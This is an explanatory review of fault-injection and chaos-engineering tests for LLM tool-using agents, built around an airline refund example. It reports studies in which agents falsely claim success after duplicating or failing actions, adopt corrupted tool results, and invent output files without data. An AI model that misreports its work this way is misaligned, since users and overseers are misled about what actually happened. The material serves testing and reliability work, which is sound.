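The score therefore depended heavily on how much the model could do from memory. Scores fell by 19% on a unit-conversion task but by 97% on one that needed live data about video games. In one run, an agent scored zero after telling the user that it couldn't query the map service and offering to try another approach. A separate scoring rule for blocked tasks would have given credit for this honest reply.

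In 55 of the 450 runs, no fault fired. In 29 of these, the agent never called a tool. One agent did a whole set of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. In the other 26 runs, the injector had chosen an intermittent fault that never became active. Leaving out all 55 runs increases the average drop from 60% to 67%, which is the average for runs with at least one fault. The 60% is the average result of turning the injector on, including the effect of agents' decisions not to use a tool, which are part of their behaviour.

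The larger model was not measurably more robust. It finished 91.1% of its runs under faults, compared with 95.6% for the smaller one, but it had also finished slightly fewer in pass-through mode. Iannillo and colleagues also compared the share of its pass-through score that each model kept. The estimated difference was almost exactly zero, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.39 to 0.37, where 1 is the whole pass-through score, so either model could still have a useful advantage. The paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is therefore stronger than its evidence, which comes from two models in one family. Recovery was also almost impossible in this test, so it was unlikely to reveal whether a more capable model recovers better.

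The choice of scaffold may matter more. Agents in LangChain lost the least, and those in the benchmark's own scaffold lost 0.93 points more, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The comparison was also uneven, because agents in the benchmark's scaffold made more tool calls and encountered an average of 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 in LangChain.

ChaosLLM's evaluation had similar limits and was smaller. Iannillo tested three older OpenAI models on five short tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill. Each model ran each task three times under each of five faults, for a total of 225 runs. Every fault lasted for the whole run.

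| Fault | Correct answers (of 45) |
|---|---|
| Slow reply | 45 |
| Obviously wrong result | 37 |
| Unreachable tool | 31 |
| Slightly wrong result | 20 |
| No reply at all | 15 |

The perfect score for slow replies means little, because the delays always fit within the 60-second limit for a run. When a tool never replied, the agents that still answered correctly had done the arithmetic themselves instead of calling it. The result for slightly wrong data is more informative. The agents gave a confident wrong answer in 24 of those 45 runs, because nothing in the tool's reply suggested an error.

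### Faults in the model's replies

AgentChaos has 65 fault settings. Forty-eight apply one of six types of fault (error, timeout, empty reply, cut-off reply, garbled text or wrong format) to either the text or the tool calls in a model's reply, with one of the four patterns of persistence described above. Another eight combine or imitate more complex problems, such as an outdated reply from a cache, and nine place a fault at a particular point in the run.

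The developers tested five agent systems with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, MapCoder's average drop with Claude was 48.6 percentage points. MapCoder uses separate agents to plan, write and debug code in a fixed order. Three systems whose agents discuss or revise their work had average drops of between 18 and 24 points. The fifth system, a single agent with tools, lost only 0.87 points, but the developers tested it on SWE-bench Pro instead, so its result isn't directly comparable.

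AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* concludes that a system's design determines its robustness and that systems rank in the same order with all four models. Its HumanEval figures only partly support this. MapCoder lost the most with every model, but the order of the others changed. EvoMAC, for example, lost the least of the four with Claude and the second most with GPT-5.2. A fixed sequence like MapCoder's does seem fragile, but the results for the other designs are too inconsistent to rank them.

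MapCoder's losses may arise because later agents build on the output of earlier ones. If half the plan is missing, the agent that writes the code may not detect the gap. A single early fault lowered success in such systems by up to 84%, so a brief fault can do lasting damage when nothing triggers a retry. Cut-off replies did the most harm of the six fault types. An error message prompts the scaffold to resend the request, but a cut-off reply can be mistaken for a complete one. Scaffold developers can catch some of these cases because model services normally report whether a reply ended naturally or reached a length limit.

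### Why results range from collapse to near-perfect tolerance

The right response to a fault depends on what still works. Chen and colleagues built BENCH2ROBUST around this idea. They assign each run to one of three scenarios, which might look like this in Ana's task:

| What fails | Right response | What the success check should require |
|---|---|---|
| The flight search times out once | Search again | Ana is on the $180 flight and has paid once |
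| `change_booking` is down, but the airline accepts a cancellation followed by a new booking | Use the other route | The same outcome |
| Every way to change the booking is down | Stop and tell Ana | Her booking is unchanged and the agent has told her the truth |

The failure scenario is fixed in advance, and every call to a blocked tool fails. If all failures were random, an agent that always retried would look robust whenever the fault happened to clear. Calls to other tools do fail at random. In the main experiment, 40% of them had a fault injected, such as a timeout, a rate limit or outdated data, with at most five faults per run.

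Chen and colleagues tested seven models on ten task sets, mostly from τ²-bench and its extensions. The success rate fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points. The exception was Qwen3-8B, whose success rate on 50 airline tasks rose from 32% to 38%, a difference of three tasks. Some of the smallest drops could also be due to chance, but there is little doubt about the general effect because nearly every combination declined.

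These losses occurred even though many of the faults were brief. The injector never made the same tool fail at random more than twice in a row, so a third attempt would always get past an error message unless the tool was blocked for the whole run. The losses were partly due to how often faults occurred. On 402 retail tasks, Qwen3-4B succeeded in about 64% of runs without faults, 53% with faults in 5% of calls, 49% with faults in 10%, and 22% with faults in 40%. A reported drop is hard to interpret without the fault rate, which largely determines its size.

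Some of the failures also come from the agents' decisions. Chen and colleagues added advice to the model's instructions about when to retry, which tools could replace each other, when to stop, and how often recovery had worked before. Qwen3-4B's success under faults rose from 20.1% to 36.9% without retraining, so many of the failed tasks must have been solvable. The study has no comparable result for tasks with every route blocked, because the benchmarks' success checks give no credit for stopping correctly.

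Kraishan's experiment shows that a single fault can have little effect. Six models attempted 24 multi-step tasks, with one fault in each faulty run. An agent counted as recovered if it left the environment in the same state as a clean run by the same model. Even two clean runs matched in only 63.3% of cases. The recovery rate after a timeout, a renamed parameter or a corrupted reply was between 59% and 61%, which is too close to the clean rate to show any harm. It fell to 39.9% after an error stating that a tool no longer existed.

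Kraishan attributes this larger drop to the loss of a capability that retrying cannot restore. However, Kraishan also writes that every fault fires once and that later calls work normally. If that applies to the missing tool, some agents may have failed because they believed an error message that was no longer true. A specification should state both how long a fault lasts and how long its error message implies it will last, since the two can differ.

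The scoring rule also affects results, as AgentCheck shows. Mazumder and Lia ran five combinations of model and scaffold through 120 scenarios, of which 40 had tool errors, 40 had bad data and 40 were deliberate attacks. In the scenarios with tool errors, such as timeouts and denied permissions, agents passed if they reported the problem and did not invent a result. They passed 184 of 200 runs. In the scenarios with bad data, such as outdated or contradictory values, they passed 95 of 200. In one of these, the tool gave India's population from the 2011 census, about 1.21 billion, when asked for the latest figure. The tool's reply included the year, but three of the five agents presented the number as current.

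The high pass rate for tool errors is consistent with MCP-Injector's low scores. AgentCheck passes an agent that says "the flight search is unavailable", whereas MCP-Injector's grader would give it close to zero for not finishing the task. A deployment team needs both measurements, because Ana wants to reach Denver on Thursday, but if the booking fails, she would rather be told than receive a false confirmation.

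Mazumder and Lia also tested whether automatic retries help, using Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model. With retries, it passed all ten timeout scenarios and all ten permission scenarios, up from three of each. The improvement for timeouts is believable, but retries helped in the permission scenarios only because AgentCheck changes a single reply, so the repeated call received the genuine result. A real service that denies permission will normally deny it again, and retrying would only add calls.

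Retries did not help with outdated data, where Llama passed four scenarios without retries and three with them. The retry code responds to errors, and outdated data does not cause one. To catch outdated data, the scaffold would have to check the reply's content, for example by comparing the data's date with the date the user asked about.

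## Working out what a failed fault test shows

Suppose `change_booking` returns "status: success", but the airline's database still has Ana on the Tuesday flight. The agent tells her she is booked for Thursday, and the run fails. The agent may have re-read the booking before replying and ignored the Tuesday flight, re-read it only after replying, or never re-read it. It may also have had no tool for reading bookings, so it could not check. The success check records the same failure in all four cases, even though a missing tool, unlike ignoring the booking record, is not a problem with the model.

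*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to tell such cases apart, and one of its test faults is almost identical to this one.

### Three moments in a run

The method locates three steps in the record of a run:

- **T_F**, when the false reply reaches the agent. Here it is the "success" message.
- **T_E**, when the agent's context first contains enough evidence to refute that reply, such as a booking record that still shows Tuesday. If this never happens, T_E = ∞.
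- **T_S**, when the agent first uses the affected fact after T_F, in a message, a tool call or a handoff to another agent. Correct uses count as well as mistaken ones.

The order of T_E and T_S gives three cases:

- before use: T_E < T_S
- after use: T_S < T_E < ∞
- never: T_E = ∞

In He and colleagues' airline example, the agent in one run tells the customer that the flight has changed and then reads the unchanged reservation. In another run, the agent reads the reservation first and still makes the same false claim. Only the second run is evidence that the agent ignores what it has seen.

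Evidence counts against a false reply only if it comes from a source at least as authoritative as the reply, concerns the same booking in the same state, and hasn't been altered by the injector. Combined with what the agent already knows, it must also be enough to show that the reply is false. For example, a shop's product record lists the valid options for a product, but the agent can't use it to show that an option in an order is wrong until it knows which version the customer bought.

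He and colleagues ruled out the fourth possibility, that the agent had no way to know, before running any agents. They accepted a test case only if they could demonstrate a series of permitted tool calls that would reveal the evidence before first use. In SSCBench, "never" therefore means the agent could have obtained the evidence but didn't.

### What SSCBench found

The benchmark uses tau-bench's retail and airline tasks and four faults, with 30 cases per fault. One fault moves a return flight to an earlier date, one changes a payment's type, one changes the option on an ordered item, and one suppresses a booking change but still reports success. Five model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, attempted a faulty case only after solving the clean version. This produced 1,191 runs, and the fault was triggered in all but two.

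The main analysis uses one run per model and case. When the booking change was suppressed, agents relied on the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs. The row totals below are calculated from the shares published for each model.

| Refuting evidence visible | Runs | Agent relied on the false confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 57 | 17 |
| After first use | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

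Of the 101 agents that relied on the confirmation, 44 eventually saw the evidence against it, but only 17 saw it in time. Counting all 44 as having ignored the evidence would overstate the problem more than twofold.

Agents that checked in time avoided the error in 40 of 57 runs. This doesn't prove that checking prevented it, because a model that checks may also be more careful in other ways. But two controlled changes also suggest that checking helps. When He and colleagues made the database agree with the false confirmation, agents relied on the confirmation in all 56 paired runs, up from 47. When they removed a cue that prompted agents to re-read the reservation, agents relied on it in all 115 runs, up from 76, and none saw the evidence before first use.

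Models with the same failure rate failed in different ways. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra both relied on the false confirmation in every run, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro never read the refuting evidence in its 30 runs, while GPT-5.6-Terra read it too late in 20 of its 25. GPT-5.6-Luna read the reservation in time in all 29 runs and relied on the false confirmation once. At least 13 of the 17 runs in which an agent disregarded timely evidence came from DeepSeek Flash, so 17 in 57 is not a typical rate for current models.

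The timing class can also differ between repetitions of the same test. In repeated runs of three of the models, 11 of 89 combinations of model and test case changed timing class. A tester therefore has to classify each run rather than each test.

In every run with an altered return date or payment type, the agent had evidence in its context that refuted the false value before it first used that value. Agents adopted the false date in all 149 runs and the false payment type in 89 of 150. However, they may not have recognised the evidence. To catch the wrong date, for example, an agent had to notice that the return flight now left before the outbound one.

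Late evidence often led agents to back away from the false claim. Of the 27 agents that read the reservation after making the claim, 26 no longer stood by it at the end of the run. Of the 17 that had read the reservation before making the claim, 14 still stood by it. He and colleagues therefore separate preventing an error, retracting it, and repairing its effects. Apologizing to Ana retracts the error, but repairing its effects also requires getting her a seat on Thursday.

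### When the agent has the evidence and still gets it wrong

An agent's written reasoning can show whether it detected a conflict. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, corrupted the replies of a web search, a code-running tool and a second model that summarised documents. They separately scored the questions each of their 14 models could answer correctly without a tool. The models still adopted the corrupted content in 56% of these search questions and 34% of these calculations. Without a tool, all 14 correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II after a corrupted search.

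When two Qwen models repeated a wrong calculation in their answers, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases and often contained the correct value. Across search and calculation, only 4.2% of answers containing corrupted content warned the user. "Ignored the evidence" is a fair description of these runs.

As AgentCheck's results suggested, agents react much better to explicit errors than to bad data. In Kraishan's experiment, they reported a problem in 91.3% of runs where a tool returned an error message and 58.8% of runs where it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of clean runs where the call succeeded, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms. Models with extended reasoning noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than those without it, although they changed their next action more often.

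An agent can notice an error and still respond wrongly. Woo and colleagues found that moving an error message changes whether agents retry. They tested 13 open models on temporary errors, where the agent should retry, fixable errors, where it should correct the call, and permanent errors, where it should stop and tell the user. With the message in the tool's reply, Qwen3-8B retried after none of 60 temporary errors. When the researchers deleted the failed call and restated the error in a note in the user's message, the model retried after all 60. But the same change made it worse at handling permanent errors. It stopped after only 36 of 60, down from all 60.

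In a second study, every note included a sentence of advice on what to do next. Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly after 95% of permanent errors when it received the original message, 2% when a note replaced the failed call, and 100% when the failed call stayed in the conversation and the note followed in a new user turn.

Woo and colleagues built this last version into the software that runs the model. It raised success after explicit errors on ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks. Woo and colleagues also tested a coding agent with two models on six tasks in which a data service refused access. The agent wrote a results file in 5 of 12 runs without the change, although it had no data, but with the change it reported the access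 problem in all 12 runs and invented nothing.

No single placement was best for every model, but if moving the same words changes the outcome, a tester should attribute the failure to the model and scaffold together. Advice to retry is safe only when repeating the call can't duplicate a real-world effect.

### When the agent never looks or cannot know

Many errors happen before the agent has the evidence it needs. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested ten combinations of model and scaffold on tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge. On tasks that called for a single action, agents that acted did so before establishing the required facts in 37% to 67% of runs, depending on the combination. When they established the facts first, nine of the ten combinations acted correctly at least 93% of the time.

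Skipping a check can make a task fail. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave agents out-of-date notes on how to use their tools. When the agent wrote data the old way and didn't read it back, 183 of 184 runs failed. When it did read the data back, 94 of 97 runs succeeded. Yet agents can learn not to check. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) reproduces a lesson that an agent's memory system had stored from earlier tasks, saying that the agent should trust explicit success messages because further checks waste steps. That policy saves money as long as the messages are true, but it would leave Ana without a seat.

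Sometimes the tools give too little information for any agent to respond well. Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, caused 21 failures on ten MCP servers. Machine-readable fields flagged 18 of them as failures but never gave a specific cause, a fix, or a rule on whether it was safe to repeat the call. The accompanying text often gave more detail, so a scaffold that passes on only the fields could leave an agent with no way to know these things. The sample is too small to estimate how common this is.

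### Recovering the events from a trace

He and colleagues checked their measurements by having three people review 120 traces (step-by-step records of runs), with a fourth settling disagreements. Their software, which used a written description of each fault and the evidence refuting it, matched the final human labels on reliance in 111 of 120 traces and on timing in 66 of 70.

General-purpose methods did worse. A language model that read only the trace, the tool list and the company policy scored 0.64 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. It located the exact step of first reliance in 34% of cases. When it was also given the fault description, it scored 0.82 and located the step in 49% of cases. AgentRx, an existing diagnosis tool, scored 0.82 and 51% after a similar adaptation.

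AgentRx found about 90% of cases of reliance when the refuting evidence appeared somewhere in the trace, but only 9% when it never appeared. Without that evidence, a false confirmation looks like a true one, so a tester who depended on such a tool would miss most of the agents that never looked for the evidence.

Diagnosis is harder still when whoever reads the trace doesn't know which fault to look for. *When Agentic Executions Fail* tests this with AgentChaosBench, a set of 275 traces from five multi-agent systems that includes ten types of fault, as well as fault-free controls. The best of five models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, identified the right fault type in 24.8% of faulty traces, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It identified the right component in 31% and got both right in 22%.

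Every model listed the right answer among its top three guesses in at least 23 of 25 traces with an explicit tool failure, but in at most one of 25 with a bypassed guardrail. Providing a fault-free trace of the same task helped models identify faults that change something measurable. For Qwen3-14B, it raised the share of traces with the right answer in the top three by 55 percentage points for oversized replies and 35 for slow tools. It didn't help with bypassed guardrails, because a forged approval looks just like a real one.

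These results probably understate how well faults can be identified. Four of the five models were small, and the study didn't test simple rules, which could easily spot a 15-second delay or three identical calls. A tester who injects a fault also knows its type and location from the injector's log. The low scores are a bigger concern for failures in live systems, where no such log exists.

### From timing to cause

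A trace can show that an agent saw the evidence and then made the error, but not what the agent would have done if it had not seen that evidence. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a causal claim requires a rerun. The tester restores the state saved just before the error, changes only the suspected part of the history, and lets the same agent continue.

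The tester also has to confirm that the restored state behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 states of an environment whose tools failed at random. Restored copies of the same state always agreed with each other, but for 9 of the 24 states they differed from the original run. When the tools failed more often, the copies differed from the original for 20 states. The random number generator caused the differences, as it did in Liu and Lu's replays. Restoring the generator's position removed all of them.

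A rerun may also succeed by luck. To correct for this, *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) replaces one action, lets the agent continue five times, and measures how much more often it succeeds than when it continues from the original action. Over 62 failed runs, the replacements suggested by the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. Such a gain shows that changing the action affects the outcome, though the failure may have started elsewhere.

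### A procedure for sorting failures

1. Before the test, write down what would refute the injected falsehood, and confirm that the agent's tools can reveal it before the agent has to use the affected fact.
2. After the run, confirm from the injector's log that the fault fired and that the false reply reached the model.
3. Find the first message or action that depends on the affected fact, and note whether it is wrong.
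4. Find the step at which the refuting evidence was complete, if there was one, and compare it with the first use.
5. If the evidence never appeared, see whether the agent tried to get it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) has a separate label for checks that return nothing usable, for example because of a timeout. An agent whose check timed out did look.
6. Note whether the agent later retracted the error and whether it repaired the effects.
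7. Before naming a cause, rerun from the saved state with only the suspected cause changed, alongside a control with nothing changed.

| Finding | Claim it supports | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence visible before use | The agent relied on a falsehood despite contrary evidence in its context | Change the model, its instructions or where the evidence appears |
| Evidence visible only after use | The agent acted before checking | Require the check before the action |
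| Evidence available but never sought | The agent did not verify the reply | Have the scaffold read the record back automatically |
| Evidence unavailable | The system cannot detect this fault | Add a tool or a human check |

If the first use of the fact is correct, the tester should keep looking for a later mistake. The tester should separately count runs that don't fit any row, such as those where reviewers can't agree on the first use, because leaving them out would change the totals used in every other claim.

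### When only the harm matters

Ana arrives on Thursday without a seat whether the agent ignored her booking record or never opened it, so the overall rate of 101 in 141 is more useful than the breakdown for deciding whether to deploy the agent. He et al. accept that this rate is valid evidence of how often the fault leads to an error. The airline needs the breakdown to fix the agent or explain the failure.

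The airline still has to count harm that doesn't show up in the database. Kraishan points out that a wrong value can change what an agent tells the user even if the agent only reads it.

The overall rate also depends on the test's interface. Agents in SSCBench relied on the false confirmation far more often without the cue to re-read the reservation, so an airline whose tools have no such cue should expect a worse result. A harmless outcome may also be luck. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that refunds a duplicate charge without first confirming that it is a duplicate. The customer gets the right refund, but the agent would also have refunded a genuine charge.

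## Running chaos experiments on a deployed agent system

Most of the fault tests described so far run an agent on benchmark tasks. In a chaos experiment, testers inject a fault into the whole running system, which includes the company's own scaffold, records, alarms and staff, and compare the result with a prediction they wrote down beforehand.

Suppose Ana paid $180 for a flight that left late, and the airline owes her a $60 refund. The airline's agent calls a tool named `refund_payment`. The payment provider sends the $60, but its confirmation gets lost and the call times out. If the agent calls the tool again, Ana may receive $120. If it doesn't, it may tell her the refund failed.

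A partial refund makes a better test than a full one. Providers normally refuse to refund more than the original charge, so they would reject a second $180 refund, which would hide the agent's careless retry. A second $60 refund would go through and expose it.

### Define normal behaviour

For a video service, one number such as videos started per second can stand for normal behaviour. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025) describes a tool that uses several measured values instead, each with a threshold, and writes scripts that check them during the experiment. This format also suits agents, but uptime and response time can't be the only values. An agent that promptly refunds Ana twice keeps every service up. The airline should also measure:

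- **Final states:** the share of refunds where the provider's records show the right amount, paid once.
- **Honest reports:** the share of the agent's closing messages that match those records.
- **Cost:** tokens, tool calls and staff time per refund.
- **Loops:** the share of runs in which the agent keeps repeating a call or reaches its step limit.

Chaos experiments need to measure honesty separately because agents rarely report their own mistakes. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on simulated business tasks with lost, delayed and repeated requests, and graded the runs against a complete record of what took effect. In 90% of the runs where an agent duplicated an action, it reported the task as completed.

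Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, planted four hazards in AppWorld's simulated apps, including a failed write that may have taken effect. Across 16 models, false claims of success rose from 27.4% of runs to 61.4% when all four hazards were present. The share of failed runs rose almost in proportion, from 30.5% to 68.7%, so the agents were probably failing more often rather than becoming less honest. An alarm based on the agents' own reports would have missed most of the failures.

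### State an expectation and choose the fault

"The agent handles payment timeouts gracefully" is too vague for an experiment to disprove. A usable expectation for the refund is "If the provider pays Ana but the confirmation gets lost, she receives $60 once. The agent confirms the refund only after checking it. If it can't check, it tells her so and passes the case to a person."

The fault follows from the expectation. The injector lets the real call run, discards the reply and returns the provider's usual timeout error. But the agent would see the same error if the money had never left, so the experiment needs more than one case:

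| Case | What happens to the $60 | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Lost request | The provider never pays it | Check, then request it again |
| Lost reply | The provider has already paid it | Check, then leave it alone |
| Late payment | The provider pays it 90 seconds after the request | Repeat only in a way the provider will recognize as a repeat, or pass the case to a person |

An agent that never retries passes the second case and fails the first. An agent that always retries does the opposite.

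Li's results show why the third case belongs in the test. When the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked whether it had happened before trying again. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs, because the check found no sign of it. Waiting didn't help, since the action happened twice in all 123 runs where an agent waited at least a minute before repeating the request. An airline that tested only the lost reply could wrongly conclude that its agent was safe.

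The agent should also have the same instructions as in real use. Every task in Li's main experiment included an instruction to perform each action exactly once. When Li removed that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that an immediate check could resolve, mostly because the weaker models became less careful.

### Limit the harm and set stopping rules

The simplest limit is to use invented customers and a test payment account. The testers should also restrict the fault to one tool, cap the number of runs and the total spending, and make sure someone is on duty who can end the experiment. Software should stop it automatically if:

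- the agent contacts a real customer or any system outside the test;
- total spending reaches the cap;
- the testers lose access to the payment records, since they could no longer see the harm;
- a real outage begins.

The last rule requires staff to tell real faults from injected ones. The software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) labels each injected fault in the trace with its type and the specification that produced it.

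Stopping an experiment takes more than turning off the fault injector. Jarmak points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) that revoking a process's authority does not retract a request it has already sent. If the testers halt the refund agent while a payment is in transit, the payment can still arrive. They therefore need to block new refunds, wait for the outstanding ones to settle, and then compare the airline's records with the provider's.

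### Run the experiment and compare

The testers run each case alongside clean refunds in pass-through mode, so that they don't mistake a slowdown at the payment provider for an effect of the experiment. The criteria below assume 100 runs per case. The thresholds are illustrative, and an airline would set its own before the first run.

| Criterion | State to inspect | Pass threshold |
|---|---|---|
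| No duplicate refund | Every refund on the provider's record, including pending and reversed ones | No duplicates |
| Honest report | The agent's messages to Ana, compared with what it could have known at the time | No false or unsupported statements |
| Case resolved | The airline's refund record and the queue of cases passed to staff | At least 95 records match the provider's within an hour, and staff have the rest |
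| Limited cost | Tool calls, tokens, automatic retries and staff time | No run exceeds 15 tool calls, and the median cost is at most twice that of a clean refund |

The first two thresholds are zero because those errors lose money or mislead a customer, while a delay is easier to fix. An agent with no duplicates in 100 runs could still have a true duplicate rate of about 3%, so the airline may need more runs before using the result to approve a release.

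If an agent issues a refund twice and then reverses one, the final balance can look correct. Li still counts this as a duplicate because the second payment happened. The ordinary success check may miss such mistakes, so Lia and Dipta grade every run a second time from the database and the log of tool calls.

The inspection also has to check the record's contents. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a wrapper that checks the result of an action before retrying it. One of the paper's test tasks can leave an invoice record that exists but lacks required fields, so the wrapper checks the fields too. The check returns true, false or unknown, and testers can use the same three results. If a refund hasn't appeared, they mark it "unknown" until the longest expected delay has passed, then look again.

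Testers who find a duplicate should check whether the model or a software library sent the second request, because many libraries retry failed calls without reporting the retry to the model. When Li added such retries, the share of runs that did everything exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Each lost reply triggered a retry that repeated the action before the model received an error, so a better model would not have prevented the duplicates.

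### Repair the system: why idempotency is not enough

The usual fix for duplicate payments is to make requests idempotent, so that repeating one has no further effect. The client attaches a unique label, called an idempotency key, to the refund request. If the provider receives the same key again, it returns the stored result instead of issuing a second refund.

Idempotency keys work well when agents use them correctly. Most services in Li's experiment did not accept keys at first. After Li added key support to every action that could do harm if repeated, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second. The scaffold can prevent both mistakes by assigning one key to each refund and using it for every attempt.

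But the airline can't tell from a key whether Ana got her money. Xu studied this problem in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (November 2026), using 24 invented cases with three kinds of action: adding an alert, creating or updating a ticket, and moving a case from one state to the next. Every version of the scaffold received the same 96 pre-recorded responses from two models. Xu injected ten kinds of fault, including crashes, lost replies, repeated requests and failures to save records. A separate log at the target system recorded what actually happened. The main experiment had 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux.

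Besides using fixed IDs, the full scaffold recorded each action before sending it. Its check of the target after a fault is known as reconciliation. After the crash and repeat trials described earlier, Xu ran a separate set with lost or delayed replies, the same fault as in Ana's refund. These are the Linux results:

| Scaffold | Action happened more than once (of 100) | Outcome unknown to the scaffold (of 100) |
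|---|---|---|
| Each of three simpler versions | 66 | 100 |
| Full version without reconciliation | 0 | 100 |
| Full version | 0 | 0 |

The simpler versions repeated every alert and ticket update, which together made up 66 of the trials. The other 34 trials were state changes, which the target rejected the second time. The 66 therefore depends on the mix of actions and doesn't mean that each action had a two-in-three chance of being repeated. Without safeguards, a $60 refund would be repeated just as the alerts were.

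The middle row shows why idempotency was not enough. In Ana's case, the airline would pay her at most once but would be unable to tell her whether the money was on its way.

Successful recoveries in the main experiment also fell from 300 of 300 to 200 of 300 when Xu removed the record of actions and the functions that depend on it. But the safeguards slowed the system. On Linux, the full scaffold handled about 42 actions per second, compared with 319 for the simplest version. When Xu made the full scaffold fail to save its evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved because it marks an action as finished only when there is proof.

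Some of the contrast was inevitable because the simpler versions had no means of recovery. Turning off only reconciliation is the fairer comparison, and its result was just as clear. However, Xu built the scaffold, the target and the checks, and both platforms used the same 96 responses, so the Linux run does not independently confirm the Windows one. The study also used no live model, so it can't show what an agent would tell a customer while the outcome was unknown.

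Stripe's *Advanced error handling* describes the same limit for payments. It tells developers to treat the outcome of a timed-out request as unknown and to retry with the same key for no more than 24 hours. After that, Stripe may have deleted the key, and a retry could repeat the payment. If the original request ended in a server error, a retry with the same key returns the stored error, even if the money has moved. In both cases, Stripe tells developers to look up the payment and, if they still can't establish what happened after 24 hours, to contact its support staff before repeating anything.

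Reconciliation code can also have faults. Tests of *TrustBound* (2026), a system for controlling payments that agents start, exposed a bug in which one reconciliation process read a payment as unfinished and paused, a second recorded the final outcome, and the first then applied its older reading. A tester can check for this bug in the refund system by starting two checks on Ana's payment and delaying one of them.

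### Repeat it: the AWS guidance

A repair can make an agent worse, so testers should rerun every case, not only the one that failed. Li added a safety layer that told the model the layer would check before allowing any identical retry. With GPT-6 Sol, the duplicate rate for late payments and similar delayed actions rose from 50% to 71%. The model had sometimes passed such cases to a person, but with the layer it more often relied on the check, which could not detect a request still in transit.

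Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has published a schedule for this kind of testing. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends that teams:

- write acceptance criteria for each failure scenario, covering which fallback should start, how much loss of function is acceptable and how long recovery should take;
- run the experiments at least monthly;
- block a release when a test fails;
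- hold a rehearsal every quarter in which the operations team causes failures and practises its response;
- run the experiments in non-production environments, with the rehearsals in ones that resemble production.

A companion page from AWS also recommends running the same tests on every change to an agent and turning known failures into permanent tests.

This advice comes from a vendor, and the main page recommends AWS's own fault injection service. It gives no data to support monthly or quarterly testing. Its criteria also omit duplicate actions and false reports, which matter most for the refund agent. The faults it lists, such as throttled services and broken network connections, affect infrastructure, so the airline would still need an injector at the refund tool to drop one particular reply.

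The basic advice is still sound, especially writing criteria first and blocking releases. Testing after every change is probably more important than testing monthly, because a new model or prompt can alter the agent's behaviour at once. The monthly run is useful for catching changes the airline didn't make, such as an update at the payment provider.

First-hand accounts of regular chaos experiments mostly concern conventional software. *Executing Chaos Engineering in Production at a Critical Financial Institution* (Siqueira and Marques, 2026) describes one such programme for conventional software at the bank Bradesco, whose systems process thousands of transactions per second. The bank reportedly now detects problems in 73% less time, and the experiments reportedly exposed ten hidden weaknesses. Both figures come from the presenters' own conference summary. There seems to be no comparable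 public account from an organization that runs AI agents, so AWS's schedule remains untested advice.

Jarmak gives smaller-scale, first-hand evidence from one engineer's own systems. Making one automated workflow recoverable took 11,662 added lines of code, of which 4,665 were tests. Defining the workflow was only a small part of this, and most of the work went into things like stable IDs, steps that are safe to repeat, tests with injected failures, and reconciliation. One case can't show how much work is typical, but it suggests that an airline should plan for much more than writing the agent.

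Jarmak also describes a test the airline could run next. The tester stops the process running the agent partway through a task and starts a new one that has only the saved records to work from. The new process should identify the same completed steps and choose the same next step as the old one would have. For the refund agent, this test is most revealing just after the provider has paid Ana and before the airline has recorded the payment.

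### Staging or production

Chaos engineers traditionally prefer to test in production, the live system that customers use, because small differences in a staging copy can change the result. In August 2024, the payment company Checkout.com's documentation page *Idempotency* stated that keys expired after 24 hours in production but after 120 seconds in its test environment. An agent that retried a refund with the same key after five minutes could therefore have paid twice in the test but only once in production. The airline would have spent time repairing a fault that its customers could not encounter. A test environment that kept keys longer than production would cause the more dangerous error of missing a double refund that could happen in production.

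Chaos experiments in production are riskier when an agent can move money. In *Implementing Chaos Engineering in Financial Payment Systems*, Adedeji draws on work in regulated finance to argue that payment systems break three standard assumptions: that an experiment stops cleanly, that engineers know the possible harm in advance, and that production is an acceptable place to test. An agent makes the second assumption even weaker because it chooses its own response to a fault. After a failed refund, it might try another tool, issue a voucher or send the customer an email that can't be recalled.

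It therefore makes sense to test every fault that affects payments, bookings or messages in staging. The testers should first compare relevant settings in staging and production, such as timeouts, key expiry, retry rules, and model and prompt versions. If the staging tests pass, the airline could try milder faults in production, such as slowing flight search for a small share of customers while staff handle booking changes. It could also send $1 refunds to its own cards. If 100 of these refunds were each duplicated once, the duplicates would cost $100, compared with $6,000 for $60 refunds.

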